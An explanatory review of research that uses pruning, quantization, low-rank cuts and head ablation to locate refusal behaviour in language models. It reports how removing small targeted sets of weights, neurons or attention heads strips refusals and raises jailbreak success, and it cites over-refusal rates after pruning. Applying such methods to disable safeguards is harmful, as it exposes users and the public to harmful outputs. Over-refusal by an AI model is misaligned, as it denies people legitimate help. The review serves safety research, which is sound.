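# Using compression and ablation to find where safety behaviour sits in language models

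## What are these experiments, and what would "localized" mean?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with fraud or malware, and the models usually do. It is much less clear what that training changes inside the model, and where. One way to find out is to damage the model on purpose. Researchers set some of its numbers to zero, store them less precisely or switch off a component, then check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully and does ordinary work. If damaging a small part of the model stops the refusals but leaves its other behaviour intact, refusal depends on that part. If the model keeps refusing until the damage is severe enough to wreck it, refusal probably depends on much of the network.

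Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, suggested that if safeguards depend on few weights, that would help explain why a little further training so often removes them. Where safeguards sit also matters for compression, because people routinely shrink open models to run them on cheaper hardware and may weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

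### What there is to remove

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model often used in these experiments, has 32 layers and about eight billion weights. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately.

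Both steps add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as a shared communication channel. A head in layer 20 can still use what a head in layer 3 added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and starts again.

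The smallest part of a model that can be removed is a weight, a single number in one of the model's matrices. An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward network, with thousands of weights leading into and out of it. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are larger, and layers are larger still. The models that Li and Subramani studied, with two to four billion weights each, had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their "3% of neurons" means 3% of weights.

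A vector of 4,096 numbers is an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and models appear to represent many properties as directions in that space. Any number of heads and MLPs can push the residual stream along the same direction, so a direction doesn't belong to any single component. Removing a direction deletes some of the information passed between components but leaves the components themselves unchanged.

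### Where refusals come from

Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, including some in which an assistant declines a request. Later they train it on pairs of answers, adjusting the weights to make the preferred answer more likely than the other.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tracked this across the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with a public copy from each stage. They started the model's reply with the opening of a compliant answer and measured how often refusing or cautionary language still followed. The rate was between 33% and 50% for every copy up to and including the one fine-tuned on examples, then rose to 79% after preference training and 87% in the final model. The rate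 was already a third in the least-trained copy, probably in part because the measure counted warnings as well as refusals.

A model writes a refusal one token at a time, using the same weights it uses to write recipes and code. Opening words such as "I am sorry" or "Sure" strongly influence whether the rest of the response refuses or complies, so Wei and colleagues built one of their datasets from the opening words alone.

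### Four ways to damage a model

Pruning sets chosen weights, or whole components, to zero.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per weight, and quantizing to 4 bits leaves only sixteen possible values. Suppose those values run from -0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.237 lies between 0.15 and 0.25, so it is rounded to 0.25, an error of 0.013. This rounding changes almost every weight within the range, but never by more than 0.05. Pruning instead sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

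Low-rank reduction works on a whole weight matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simpler matrices, or terms, each of which responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. The matrix's rank is the smallest number of terms needed. Dropping a few terms changes nearly every entry in the matrix but removes only a few of the patterns it can handle. In Llama2-7B-chat, the older Meta model that Wei and colleagues studied most closely, the matrices have about 4,096 terms.

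Ablation means removing a part's contribution to see what depended on it. Ablation methods differ in what they put in its place. Zero ablation replaces the output of a part, such as an attention head, with zeros. Later layers may never have received zeros there during training and can go wrong for that reason alone. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference texts, so later layers lose only what was specific to the current input.

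The choice of replacement value matters a great deal. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that replacing a component's value deletes information and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the least damaging constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean, so most of the damage measured by zero ablation came from inserting the zero rather than from deleting information.

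Gentler replacements can make it harder to tell components apart. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, the effects of mean ablation often barely differed between groups of heads. The study relied on zeroing instead, and took a large effect only as evidence that those heads were necessary.

Directional ablation removes one direction from the residual stream. Let r be the direction, scaled to length one, and x the vector at some token. The operation replaces x with

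x − (x · r) r,

which measures how far x points along r and subtracts exactly that much. If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Everything at right angles to r stays as it was. For refusal, researchers find r by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests.

All of these operations can be used either to make a model more efficient or to find where a behaviour sits. Engineers who compress a model for efficiency choose weights they can remove or store less precisely with little effect on its output. A typical pruning method scores each weight by how much the model's output on some sample text (the calibration data) would change without it, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. To locate refusal, Wei and colleagues computed such scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that ranked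 high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. If a targeted cut like this ends refusals, that is evidence about where refusal sits. Weakened refusals after ordinary compression provide much less evidence, because nobody chose the affected weights for their bearing on safety.

### Reasoning from damage

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when injury destroys it. This method can show that a behaviour needs the region, whereas most others show only that activity in the region goes along with the behaviour (Fellows, 2012, *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*). It suits models better than brains because a researcher can make one exact cut, test the model on a thousand prompts and then undo the cut. The analogy between models and brains is limited, though. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) uses a test battery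 for aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, to describe damaged models, but explicitly rejects equating transformer components with brain areas.

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the part can produce the behaviour. Neuroscientists test sufficiency by stimulation. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on the auditory cortex, describes a case in which electrical current in one area biased a monkey's choices in a sorting task. The equivalent test in a language model is to add a direction to the residual stream and check whether the model starts refusing harmless requests. A stricter test keeps only the part in question and deletes everything else. Orgad and colleagues report that the weights they identified for writing harmful answers fail this test. The model collapses when they keep only those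 weights, because writing any sentence also depends on the parts of the model that handle language in general.

Necessity on its own is cheap. Delete the first few layers and refusals will probably stop, along with everything else the model does. What researchers want is a dissociation, damage that impairs one behaviour and spares another. Take an invented model that, when intact, refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of ordinary questions correctly:

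| | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Part A removed | 10% | 69% |
| Part B removed | 92% | 41% |

If the experiment had tested only part A, the result would be a single dissociation, and a sceptic could reply that perhaps refusal is just the more delicate ability and any damage hits it first. The philosopher Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), borrows an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice: a patient who can read common words but not rare ones gives no reason to believe in a separate system for rare words, because rare words are simply harder. Experimenters can partly answer this objection with a matched perturbation, a change of the same size in a different pattern. When Orgad and colleagues zeroed random weights, equal in number and similar in magnitude to the ones they had chosen within every matrix, almost nothing happened.

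Removing part B answers this better, because it damages ordinary work but spares refusals, so refusal cannot merely be the more easily damaged of the two. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation in 1955. Davies, again following Shallice, adds that each behaviour must also be compared across the two removals. Refusals must be rarer without A than without B, and correct answers must be rarer without B than without A. Otherwise, mild and severe damage to a single system could produce the same pattern.

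The classic human case of double dissociation concerns memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits. KF, who had a head injury on the left side, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. KF's case was hard to reconcile with the theory of the time, which held that everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. Davies regards a double dissociation as support for the best available explanation, not as proof. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field also form a double dissociation, but it would be odd to conclude that vision has a separate module for each spot.

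### Four meanings of "localized"

Researchers who call a behaviour localized may mean that it is sparse, separable, confined to adjacent layers, or not redundant.

A behaviour is sparse if it depends on a small share of the weights or components. Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced their models' ability to write harmful answers by zeroing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. They also point to earlier work on "super weights", individual weights whose loss can cripple a model's general functioning. A behaviour that relies on a super weight can therefore be sparse and still be impossible to remove by zeroing that weight without damaging the rest of the model.

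A behaviour is "separable" if it can be removed while other abilities stay intact. Teuber drew a similar distinction, asking whether a function depends on one region and no other, and separately whether that region is dedicated to the function. A region can be important to a function without being dedicated to it. Whether a behaviour looks separable can also depend on the size of the unit studied. Li and Subramani looked for circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out a behaviour, in six tasks such as addition and school science questions. When they built circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit (5.4 points under a second scoring method). Circuits built from MLP neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but they varied much more between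 examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with roughly 80 to 90% for heads and MLP blocks.

A behaviour could also be localized in depth, meaning confined to a few consecutive layers. Orgad and colleagues took a set of weights whose removal ends refusals and pruned only those within a band of consecutive layers. Five layers out of 32 were enough in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as were six of 48 and seven of 64 in two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They then tried the same search on the weights behind harmful answers. In all three models, no band they tested that covered a quarter of the layers or less matched the effect of pruning the full set, and in both Qwen models even half the layers fell short. So the ability to write harmful answers, though extremely sparse and fairly separable, is spread through the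 depth of the network. The narrow band found for refusal need not contain everything that refusal uses, because removing one necessary part of a process is enough to stop it.

Lastly, a behaviour may be redundant, meaning that several parts can produce it and one can take over if another is removed. Removing parts one at a time is a poor way to detect this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment on BERT, an early Google language model, in which most of the 144 heads turned out to contribute little. Either those heads were idle or others compensated for them, and removing heads one at a time cannot show which. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing one particular unit alone barely changed the score, but when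 they silenced units in many combinations, they found that the same unit was the most influential in the network. A refusal mechanism could likewise be sparse, separable and concentrated in a few adjacent layers, and still have a backup elsewhere.

### What the experiments measure

These experiments require counting refusals, which is harder than it sounds. Some studies search replies for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", which is quick. Others use a second language model or people to judge the replies, and these methods can give different counts.

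Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a test counts as answered. Wei and colleagues gave each damaged model 100 harmful instructions and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so even gibberish could count. Orgad and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how willing and specific it is. It still sometimes gave high scores to replies that were laid out like a harmful answer but had no usable content.

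Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, is easy to miss. After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, although most general benchmarks had shown only modest losses. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct apologized in 73.0% of its replies to the same questions but refused outright in 1.4%. Counting refusal phrases could easily misclassify those apologies as refusals.

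Researchers measure utility, or performance on ordinary tasks, to check that the cut did not simply break the model. Wei and colleagues measured it as average accuracy on six tests of reading, reasoning and common sense. The intact Llama2-7B-chat scored 0.58, and in some comparisons they accepted any score above 0.5 as reasonable. Orgad and colleagues added tests of mathematics, programming, factual recall and instruction following. They found the largest loss in instruction following, which the six tests do not cover.

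It is unclear where truthfulness belongs among these measures. TruthfulQA, a common benchmark, asks questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and Orgad and colleagues count it towards utility. A study can therefore report that utility held up without examining truthfulness separately. Truthfulness is also not quite the same as honesty, since a model may say something false because it lacks the correct information.

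Safety also involves more than refusal and honesty. Fine-tuning a model only on bad medical advice can make it give malicious answers to unrelated, innocent questions, a failure known as emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind harmful answers before such fine-tuning only occasionally reduced this failure. Removing a different set of weights, which they had identified from the bad advice, worked much better.

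## How many weights must be removed before refusals fail?

Removing about 2.4% of the weights in Llama2-7B-chat is enough to make most refusals fail, if those weights are carefully chosen. When Wei and colleagues set them to zero, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 0.92, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to 0.51. When they instead removed the weights that mattered least for safety, they could take out up to 55% with plain attack success still close to zero. The 2.4% figure therefore depends heavily on the method used to choose the weights. Later studies have questioned that method, and some cast doubt on whether there is one fixed set of weights to find.

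### Scoring a weight

To score how much each weight matters for refusing, Wei and colleagues gave Llama2-7B-chat 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public list of such requests, and collected its refusals. To score the weights for ordinary tasks, they used everyday instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public collection, after filtering out anything related to safety. They set aside another 100 AdvBench instructions for testing.

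They then scored every weight on 128 examples of each kind. One of their scores, SNIP, estimates how much less likely a given reply would become if the weight were zero. It starts from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reply, so an unlikely reply has a high loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Zeroing a weight w moves it by a distance of |w|, so the estimated change in the loss is

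|w × gradient of the loss with respect to w|,

averaged over the examples.

This estimate is linear, but the actual loss may not change linearly as a weight is reduced to zero. It also considers each weight separately, so it can miss redundant ones. Taking the absolute value discards whether zeroing a weight would make the reply more or less likely, which is why the sign matters in later work on harmful answers.

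The Wanda score, designed for ordinary compression, needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input, measured over all the tokens of the calibration replies. A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 whose input has size 4 scores 0.4. A high Wanda score on refusals means that the weight contributes strongly to its layer's output while the model writes refusals. Many such weights will also contribute strongly when the model writes anything else.

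For low-rank reduction, Wei and colleagues devised ActSVD. They ran the calibration replies through a weight matrix, collected the output vectors, and used singular value decomposition (a standard way of breaking a matrix into terms ordered by size) to find the directions along which those vectors were largest. Keeping only the top directions gives the low-rank matrix that best reproduces the original outputs on those replies. Wei and colleagues call the part of the matrix that produces output along one of these directions a "rank".

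### Why the top safety weights are the wrong ones to remove

Deleting the weights with the highest scores on refusals ended refusals in Llama2-7B-chat, but average accuracy on six tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Blind guessing would average about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two possible answers and three offer four. The model was no longer useful. Removing just the top safety rank, out of 4,096, had nearly the same effect and left accuracy at 0.38.

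Refusing a request draws on a model's general abilities. To refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, for example, a model has to parse the request, recognize that fraud is illegal and write a grammatical reply. The weights that support these abilities score high on refusals because they are used in nearly everything the model does.

This is why Wei and colleagues spared any weight that also ranked high for ordinary instructions. They drew up a refusal list and an ordinary list for each row of each matrix and removed only the set difference, the weights on the first list but not the second. Here is a row of five weights with invented numbers, scored by SNIP on a single refusal and a single ordinary answer:

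| Weight | Value | Gradient, refusal | Score, refusal | Gradient, ordinary | Score, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | -0.8 | 0.40 |
| B | -0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| E | -0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Suppose each list holds the top two weights. The refusal list is A and C, and the ordinary list is A and B, so the set difference leaves only C. A researcher who looked only at the refusal scores would have deleted A first, even though ordinary work depends on A more than on any other weight in the row.

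In the 7B model, before any weights were removed, about half of the weights on the refusal list were also on an equally long list for ordinary work. If the lists had been unrelated, very few weights would have been on both, because each list held only a few percent of the model's weights.

The equivalent for ranks is orthogonal projection. It takes the part of a matrix's output that lies along the top safety directions, subtracts whatever in that part also lies along the top utility directions, and removes the remainder from the output. For example, suppose the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the utility direction is (1, 0). An output of (3, 4) lies entirely along the safety direction, so removing that direction outright would leave (0, 0). Orthogonal projection removes only (0, 4), which leaves the utility part, (3, 0).

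### What the cuts did

Wei and colleagues tried many list lengths and numbers of ranks. The table gives some of the most effective cuts they found. An adversarial suffix is a string of characters that an attacker optimizes and appends to a request to stop the model from refusing.

| Llama-2 chat model and cut | Attack success, plain | Attack success, with suffix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
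| 7B, 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 7B, at most 96 of 4,096 ranks | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 13B, 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 13B, 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 13B, at most 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The main finding is that removing under 3% of weights or about 2.5% of ranks brings attack success close to 1 while accuracy stays above 0.5, but this needs some qualification for ranks. On plain requests, the best rank cuts in the 7B model raised attack success to only 0.65 to 0.71. In the 13B model, most of them reached 0.30 to 0.41, and the one that reached 0.91 reduced accuracy far more.

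Cuts below 1% left the model refusing most plain requests and barely reduced its accuracy, but nearly any determined attack succeeded. The intact 13B model had resisted every suffix in the test, all of them optimized on 7B models, so the rise in its attack success rate to 0.92 came from the cut. A safeguard can evidently lose most of its strength before an ordinary test of refusals shows much change.

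The model's score on the six tests of other abilities fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Guessing would score about 0.375, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The tests are also multiple choice, so a model that had become bad at writing could still do well on them.

A "sparse" set of weights can also be large. In a model of this size, 2.4% is roughly 160 million weights, thousands of times more than Orgad and colleagues later removed to suppress harmful answers.

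The study does show that the choice of weights matters. When Wei and colleagues removed weights at random, accuracy dropped below 0.5 after only 10% were gone, and refusals weakened too. Removing the weights that scored lowest for safety did much less harm, and in the 7B model it slightly improved resistance to attack. In the 13B model, resistance improved when the weights were scored with SNIP but fell when they were scored with Wanda. The random removals were part of this second experiment, however, so they are not a matched control for the targeted removals of 2% to 3%.

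### Where the safety weights were

Wei and colleagues also measured how much the two lists overlapped in each part of the model, taking the top 5% of weights from each list. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was smaller in MLP layers than in attention layers, and a similar comparison of ranks gave the same result. Refusals and ordinary tasks therefore seem easier to separate in the MLP layers.

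The researchers also compared their method with probes. For each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7B model, they trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless instructions using only that head's output. More than half of the probes were over 95% accurate, and the least accurate reached 78%. But when the researchers removed between 10 and 300 of the heads with the most accurate probes, attack success was consistently lower than with set difference at the same level of model accuracy. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head is poor evidence that refusals depend on that head.

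The comparison changes both the size of the unit removed and the way units are chosen. A head is far larger than a weight, and the probe method had no step for sparing heads used in ordinary tasks. The result therefore does not prove that attention heads are unimportant.

### Whole neurons instead of single weights

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with larger units. They hypothesise that safety training takes a model that can already answer harmful requests and teaches it little more than a choice between complying and refusing, plus a few stock ways to refuse. Such a simple choice should need few parts of the model. A finding from the older study fits this idea, since Wei and colleagues found that set difference worked about as well when they scored weights on the opening words of refusals as on whole refusals.

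Li and Kim removed MLP neurons and the corresponding channels in attention layers. They scored each unit by multiplying how much its activation varied across the calibration texts by the squared size of its outgoing weights, then subtracted its score on ordinary text from its score on refusals. They ranked units across the whole model, whereas Wei and colleagues ranked weights row by row. This gave them four classes of unit. Safety-critical units matter mainly for refusing, utility-critical units mainly for ordinary work, complex units for both, and redundant units for neither. The attack success figures below are for tests with and without a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

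| Units removed | Share of units | Accuracy | Attack success, with / without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat: none | 0% | 58.3% | 3% / 18% |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9% | 19% / 84% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 42.7% | 23% / 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 6% / 19% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct: none | 0% | 61.2% | 2% / 29% |
| Safety-critical | 1.4% | 57.6% | 80% / 93% |
| Utility-critical | 6.8% | 44.4% | 16% / 24% |
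| Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8% | 1% / 24% |

In Llama3-8B-Instruct this comes close to a double dissociation. Removing the safety-critical units hurts refusals far more than removing the utility-critical units does, and the reverse holds for accuracy. Llama2-7B-chat shows the same pattern without a system prompt. With one, removing the utility-critical units let through slightly more harmful requests (23%) than removing the safety-critical units did (19%), so it fails the comparison Davies requires. This may be because removing the utility-critical units ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and this test too could count gibberish as compliance.

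The redundant units are a useful control because removing ten times as many of them barely affected refusals in Llama2-7B-chat. However, Li and Kim set the size of each class by trying different cuts and checking the effect on safety and utility, which favours a clean separation.

Complex units are the largest class, making up about 71% of Llama2-7B-chat and 85% of Llama3-8B-Instruct. A small set of units is therefore fairly specific to refusing, but refusing also relies on much of the rest of the model. In Llama2-7B-chat, 1.30% of MLP units counted as safety-critical, compared with 0.39% of attention units, which agrees with the split between layer types in the earlier study.

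Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 gave a similar result. Removing 2% of its units raised attack success without a system prompt from 17% to 91% and lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 63.3%.

### Do the scores work on newer models?

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, supplied the missing matched control. They added random noise to the top-ranked weights, instead of removing them, and did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen weights. With noise added to 1% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's weights, attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 15.6% for random weights, almost the same as the intact model's 15.3%. It rose to 36.8% for weights chosen by Wanda, 37.6% for SNIP and 59.1% for the paper's own score. That score multiplies an estimate of how much a weight typically varies by the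 gradient of a judge model's safety rating, so it measures the effect on the safety of the model's actual replies rather than on the likelihood of one fixed refusal.

The older scores were less effective on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many alternative MLPs and uses a few of them for each token. Disturbing 5% of its weights raised attack success from 3.2% to 20.0% with SNIP and to 36.2% with the new score, while random noise raised it to 4.2%. These results are good evidence that some weights matter much more for safety than others. Because the rankings had no step to spare the weights needed for utility, the results are weak evidence that the safety weights can be separated from them.

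Using the new score, Qi and colleagues also found influential weights in different places. In ordinary ("dense") models, the most influential weights were concentrated in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, the attention weights that determine what information a head copies from earlier tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, they were mostly in the MLPs of late layers. A weight can strongly affect safety and still be hard to separate from the model's ordinary abilities, so these results do not quite contradict the finding about MLPs in Llama-2. But we cannot assume that the most influential weights are in the same places in different models.

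Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) report a less favourable result in *Imprint Reader*. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to describe what a change to the model's weights had taught it. They could then write a sentence such as "the update taught me to refuse unsafe requests" and use the copy's gradients to choose which parts of the original model to remove. For comparison, they also chose parts using set difference, Wanda and ActSVD, and at random. With each method, they looked for one set of parts whose removal would make the model refuse more and another whose removal would make it refuse less.

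The intact model refused 57.9% of 1,253 harmful requests. Removing 0.5% of its parts with the new method raised this rate to 64.1% or lowered it to 55.4%, depending on the target. Most of the older methods shifted the rate in the same direction regardless of target, or hardly changed it, and cuts guided by Wanda and ActSVD produced a lot of garbled text.

That garbling is a reason to distrust early counts of successful attacks, but it is weaker evidence against set difference. Chen and colleagues used Wanda and ActSVD without excluding the weights that matter for utility, and Wei and colleagues had already reported that such cuts wreck the model. Chen and colleagues also zeroed entire rows of weight matrices, each with thousands of weights, so even their version of set difference could not spare a useful weight in a row marked for removal. They removed at most 0.5% of weights, well short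 of the 2% to 3% that had to be removed before the Llama-2 models answered plain requests. Their new method reduced refusals by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Do different examples lead to the same weights?

If refusals have a definite location, different sets of harmful requests should identify the same location. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by computing SNIP and Wanda scores with ten safety datasets on both Llama-2 chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They divided the number of weights selected using all ten datasets by the number selected using at least one, so perfect agreement would give 1.

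Agreement ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 with SNIP, depending on the model and the length of the lists, and from 0.55 to 0.72 with Wanda. After the researchers subtracted the utility weights, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 for SNIP and between 0.25 and 0.37 for Wanda. Agreement was therefore lowest for the weights that set difference would remove. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets with more similar content tended to yield more similar sets of weights (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77).

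This measure is strict, because a weight selected using nine datasets but narrowly missed using the tenth counts as a disagreement, and any two noisy rankings will differ near the cutoff. Low overlap also does not show that the cuts would have different effects, since two different sets of weights might disable the same process. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that one particular 3% of weights holds the safeguards. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may be spread out and depend on the input, or that its region may have no precise boundary. They also cite *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which found that the parts of the weights most altered by safety training strengthened useful and safe behaviour equally.

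### What happens when the safety weights cannot change

Further training can make a model stop refusing, even when the training data is harmless. If this happens because the training damages a small set of safety weights, freezing those weights should protect the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by training Llama2-7B-chat on harmless examples from Alpaca while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety.

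Freezing weights reduced attack success by much only when the model was trained on very few examples. With nothing frozen, attack success reached 0.53 after training on 10 examples, 0.91 after 50 and 0.94 after 100. Freezing 67% of the weights lowered these rates to 0.23, 0.85 and 0.89. Freezing 48% lowered the rate to 0.34 with 10 examples but made no difference with 50 or 100.

This undercuts the explanation the researchers had hoped to support, that training removes safeguards easily because they rest on few weights. Training could remove the safeguards almost as well without changing those weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new routes around the original mechanism. That is plausible, since the weights still free to change can learn to cancel what the frozen ones add to the residual stream. Pruning can identify what the finished model relies on when it refuses, but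 not every place where a change would stop the refusals, and there may be a great many such places. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* describes earlier work that found a "basin" of weight settings within which random changes leave a model safe, while fine-tuning moves the weights out of it.

Li and Kim report the opposite result, that freezing does preserve safety. They froze the safety-critical units and the top 6% of complex units in Llama2-7B-chat and trained the rest on the whole of Alpaca. Attack success on AdvBench ended at 2.96%, against 5.3% with nothing frozen. But Wei and colleagues, who used the same model and also measured attack success by counting refusal phrases, had seen 94% after just 100 Alpaca examples with nothing frozen. The two training runs damaged safety to very different degrees, so the freezing results cannot be compared directly. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues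 (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results even after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

In Li and Kim's own experiments, freezing helped much less when training did serious damage. Llama3-8B-Instruct went from 1.5% to 61% after training on Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions. Freezing the smaller set of units held it to 51%, and freezing every safety-critical and complex unit held it to 41%. For Mistral trained on Alpaca, the figure was 90% with nothing frozen and 72% with the larger set frozen. The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, freezing slows the loss of refusals but does not prevent it.

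When Li and Kim trained Llama2-7B-chat on Dolly with nothing frozen, about two thirds of its safety-critical units became complex units. Freezing additional complex units, up to about 9% of the model, protected refusals better, so freezing only the small set of units whose removal ends refusals was not enough.

Qi and colleagues got much better protection, but they had to freeze 90% of the weights. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to classify news articles, letting only the 10% of weights with the least influence on safety change. Attack success on HarmBench rose from 15.0% to 15.8%. The choice of weights mattered, because attack success rose to 25.4% when they let a random 10% change instead. The model learned the new task about equally well either way.

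## Do refusals depend on particular attention heads or neurons?

In some models, disabling one attention head or a few dozen neurons makes refusals much rarer. In others, disabling twenty heads has had almost no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers chose the heads or neurons, how they disabled them and what they counted as a refusal.

Heads and neurons are more natural units than single weights, because each computes something that later layers can use. A head draws information from some earlier tokens more than others. An MLP neuron activates when the residual stream contains a certain pattern, and then adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation.

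### Ranking the heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched for heads that matter for refusing in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a chat model that other developers built on the same Llama-2 base. Their score, Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request with and without a given head. If a token has probability p in the intact model and q once the head is disabled, Ships is the sum over all tokens of

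p × log(p / q),

a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. It is zero if disabling the head changes nothing.

The score is meant to measure how much the probability of refusing falls. An intact chat model nearly always refuses harmful requests, so Zhou and colleagues assume that any large change is a move towards complying. But the formula also counts changes towards refusing. Suppose a model starts its reply with a refusing word with probability 0.95 and a complying word with probability 0.05. Disabling one head shifts these to 0.60 and 0.40, for a score of 0.33. Disabling another shifts them to 0.999 and 0.001, which makes the model refuse more reliably but still scores 0.15. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads that work against refusing in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. A head would also score high if disabling it made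 the model produce gibberish, so a high score only makes a head a candidate for supporting refusals.

Zhou and colleagues therefore disabled the top-scoring head for each request and let the model write a reply. The average attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. A single head makes up about 0.006% of Llama-2's weights.

The top head can differ from one request to the next. To find heads that matter for many requests, the researchers collected the final residual-stream vectors for a set of harmful requests and found the main directions of those vectors. They then measured how far disabling a head rotated those directions. Their search algorithm, Sahara, uses this second score to build a group of heads. It disables each head in turn and selects the one that rotates the directions furthest. It then tests each remaining head together with those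 already selected, adding one at a time, up to a total of five.

Llama-2 has 1,024 heads, so choosing three one at a time takes about 3,000 trials, while testing every group of three would take about 178 million. But choosing one at a time can miss redundant heads, because it picks the first head by its individual effect.

### Flattening a head or silencing it

Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways. The first makes a head attend equally to every earlier token, so it still writes to the residual stream, but only an unweighted average of information from those tokens. The second shrinks the head's output to nearly zero, which is close to zero ablation. The table shows how much each method changed the attack success rate on two public sets of harmful requests when applied to the heads that Sahara selected.

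| Model and treatment | One head, MaliciousInstruct | One head, JailbreakBench | Three heads, MaliciousInstruct | Three heads, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, flattened | +0.63 | +0.58 | +0.72 | +0.68 |
| Llama-2, shrunk | +0.01 | -0.01 | +0.02 | -0.01 |
| Vicuna, flattened | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.41 |
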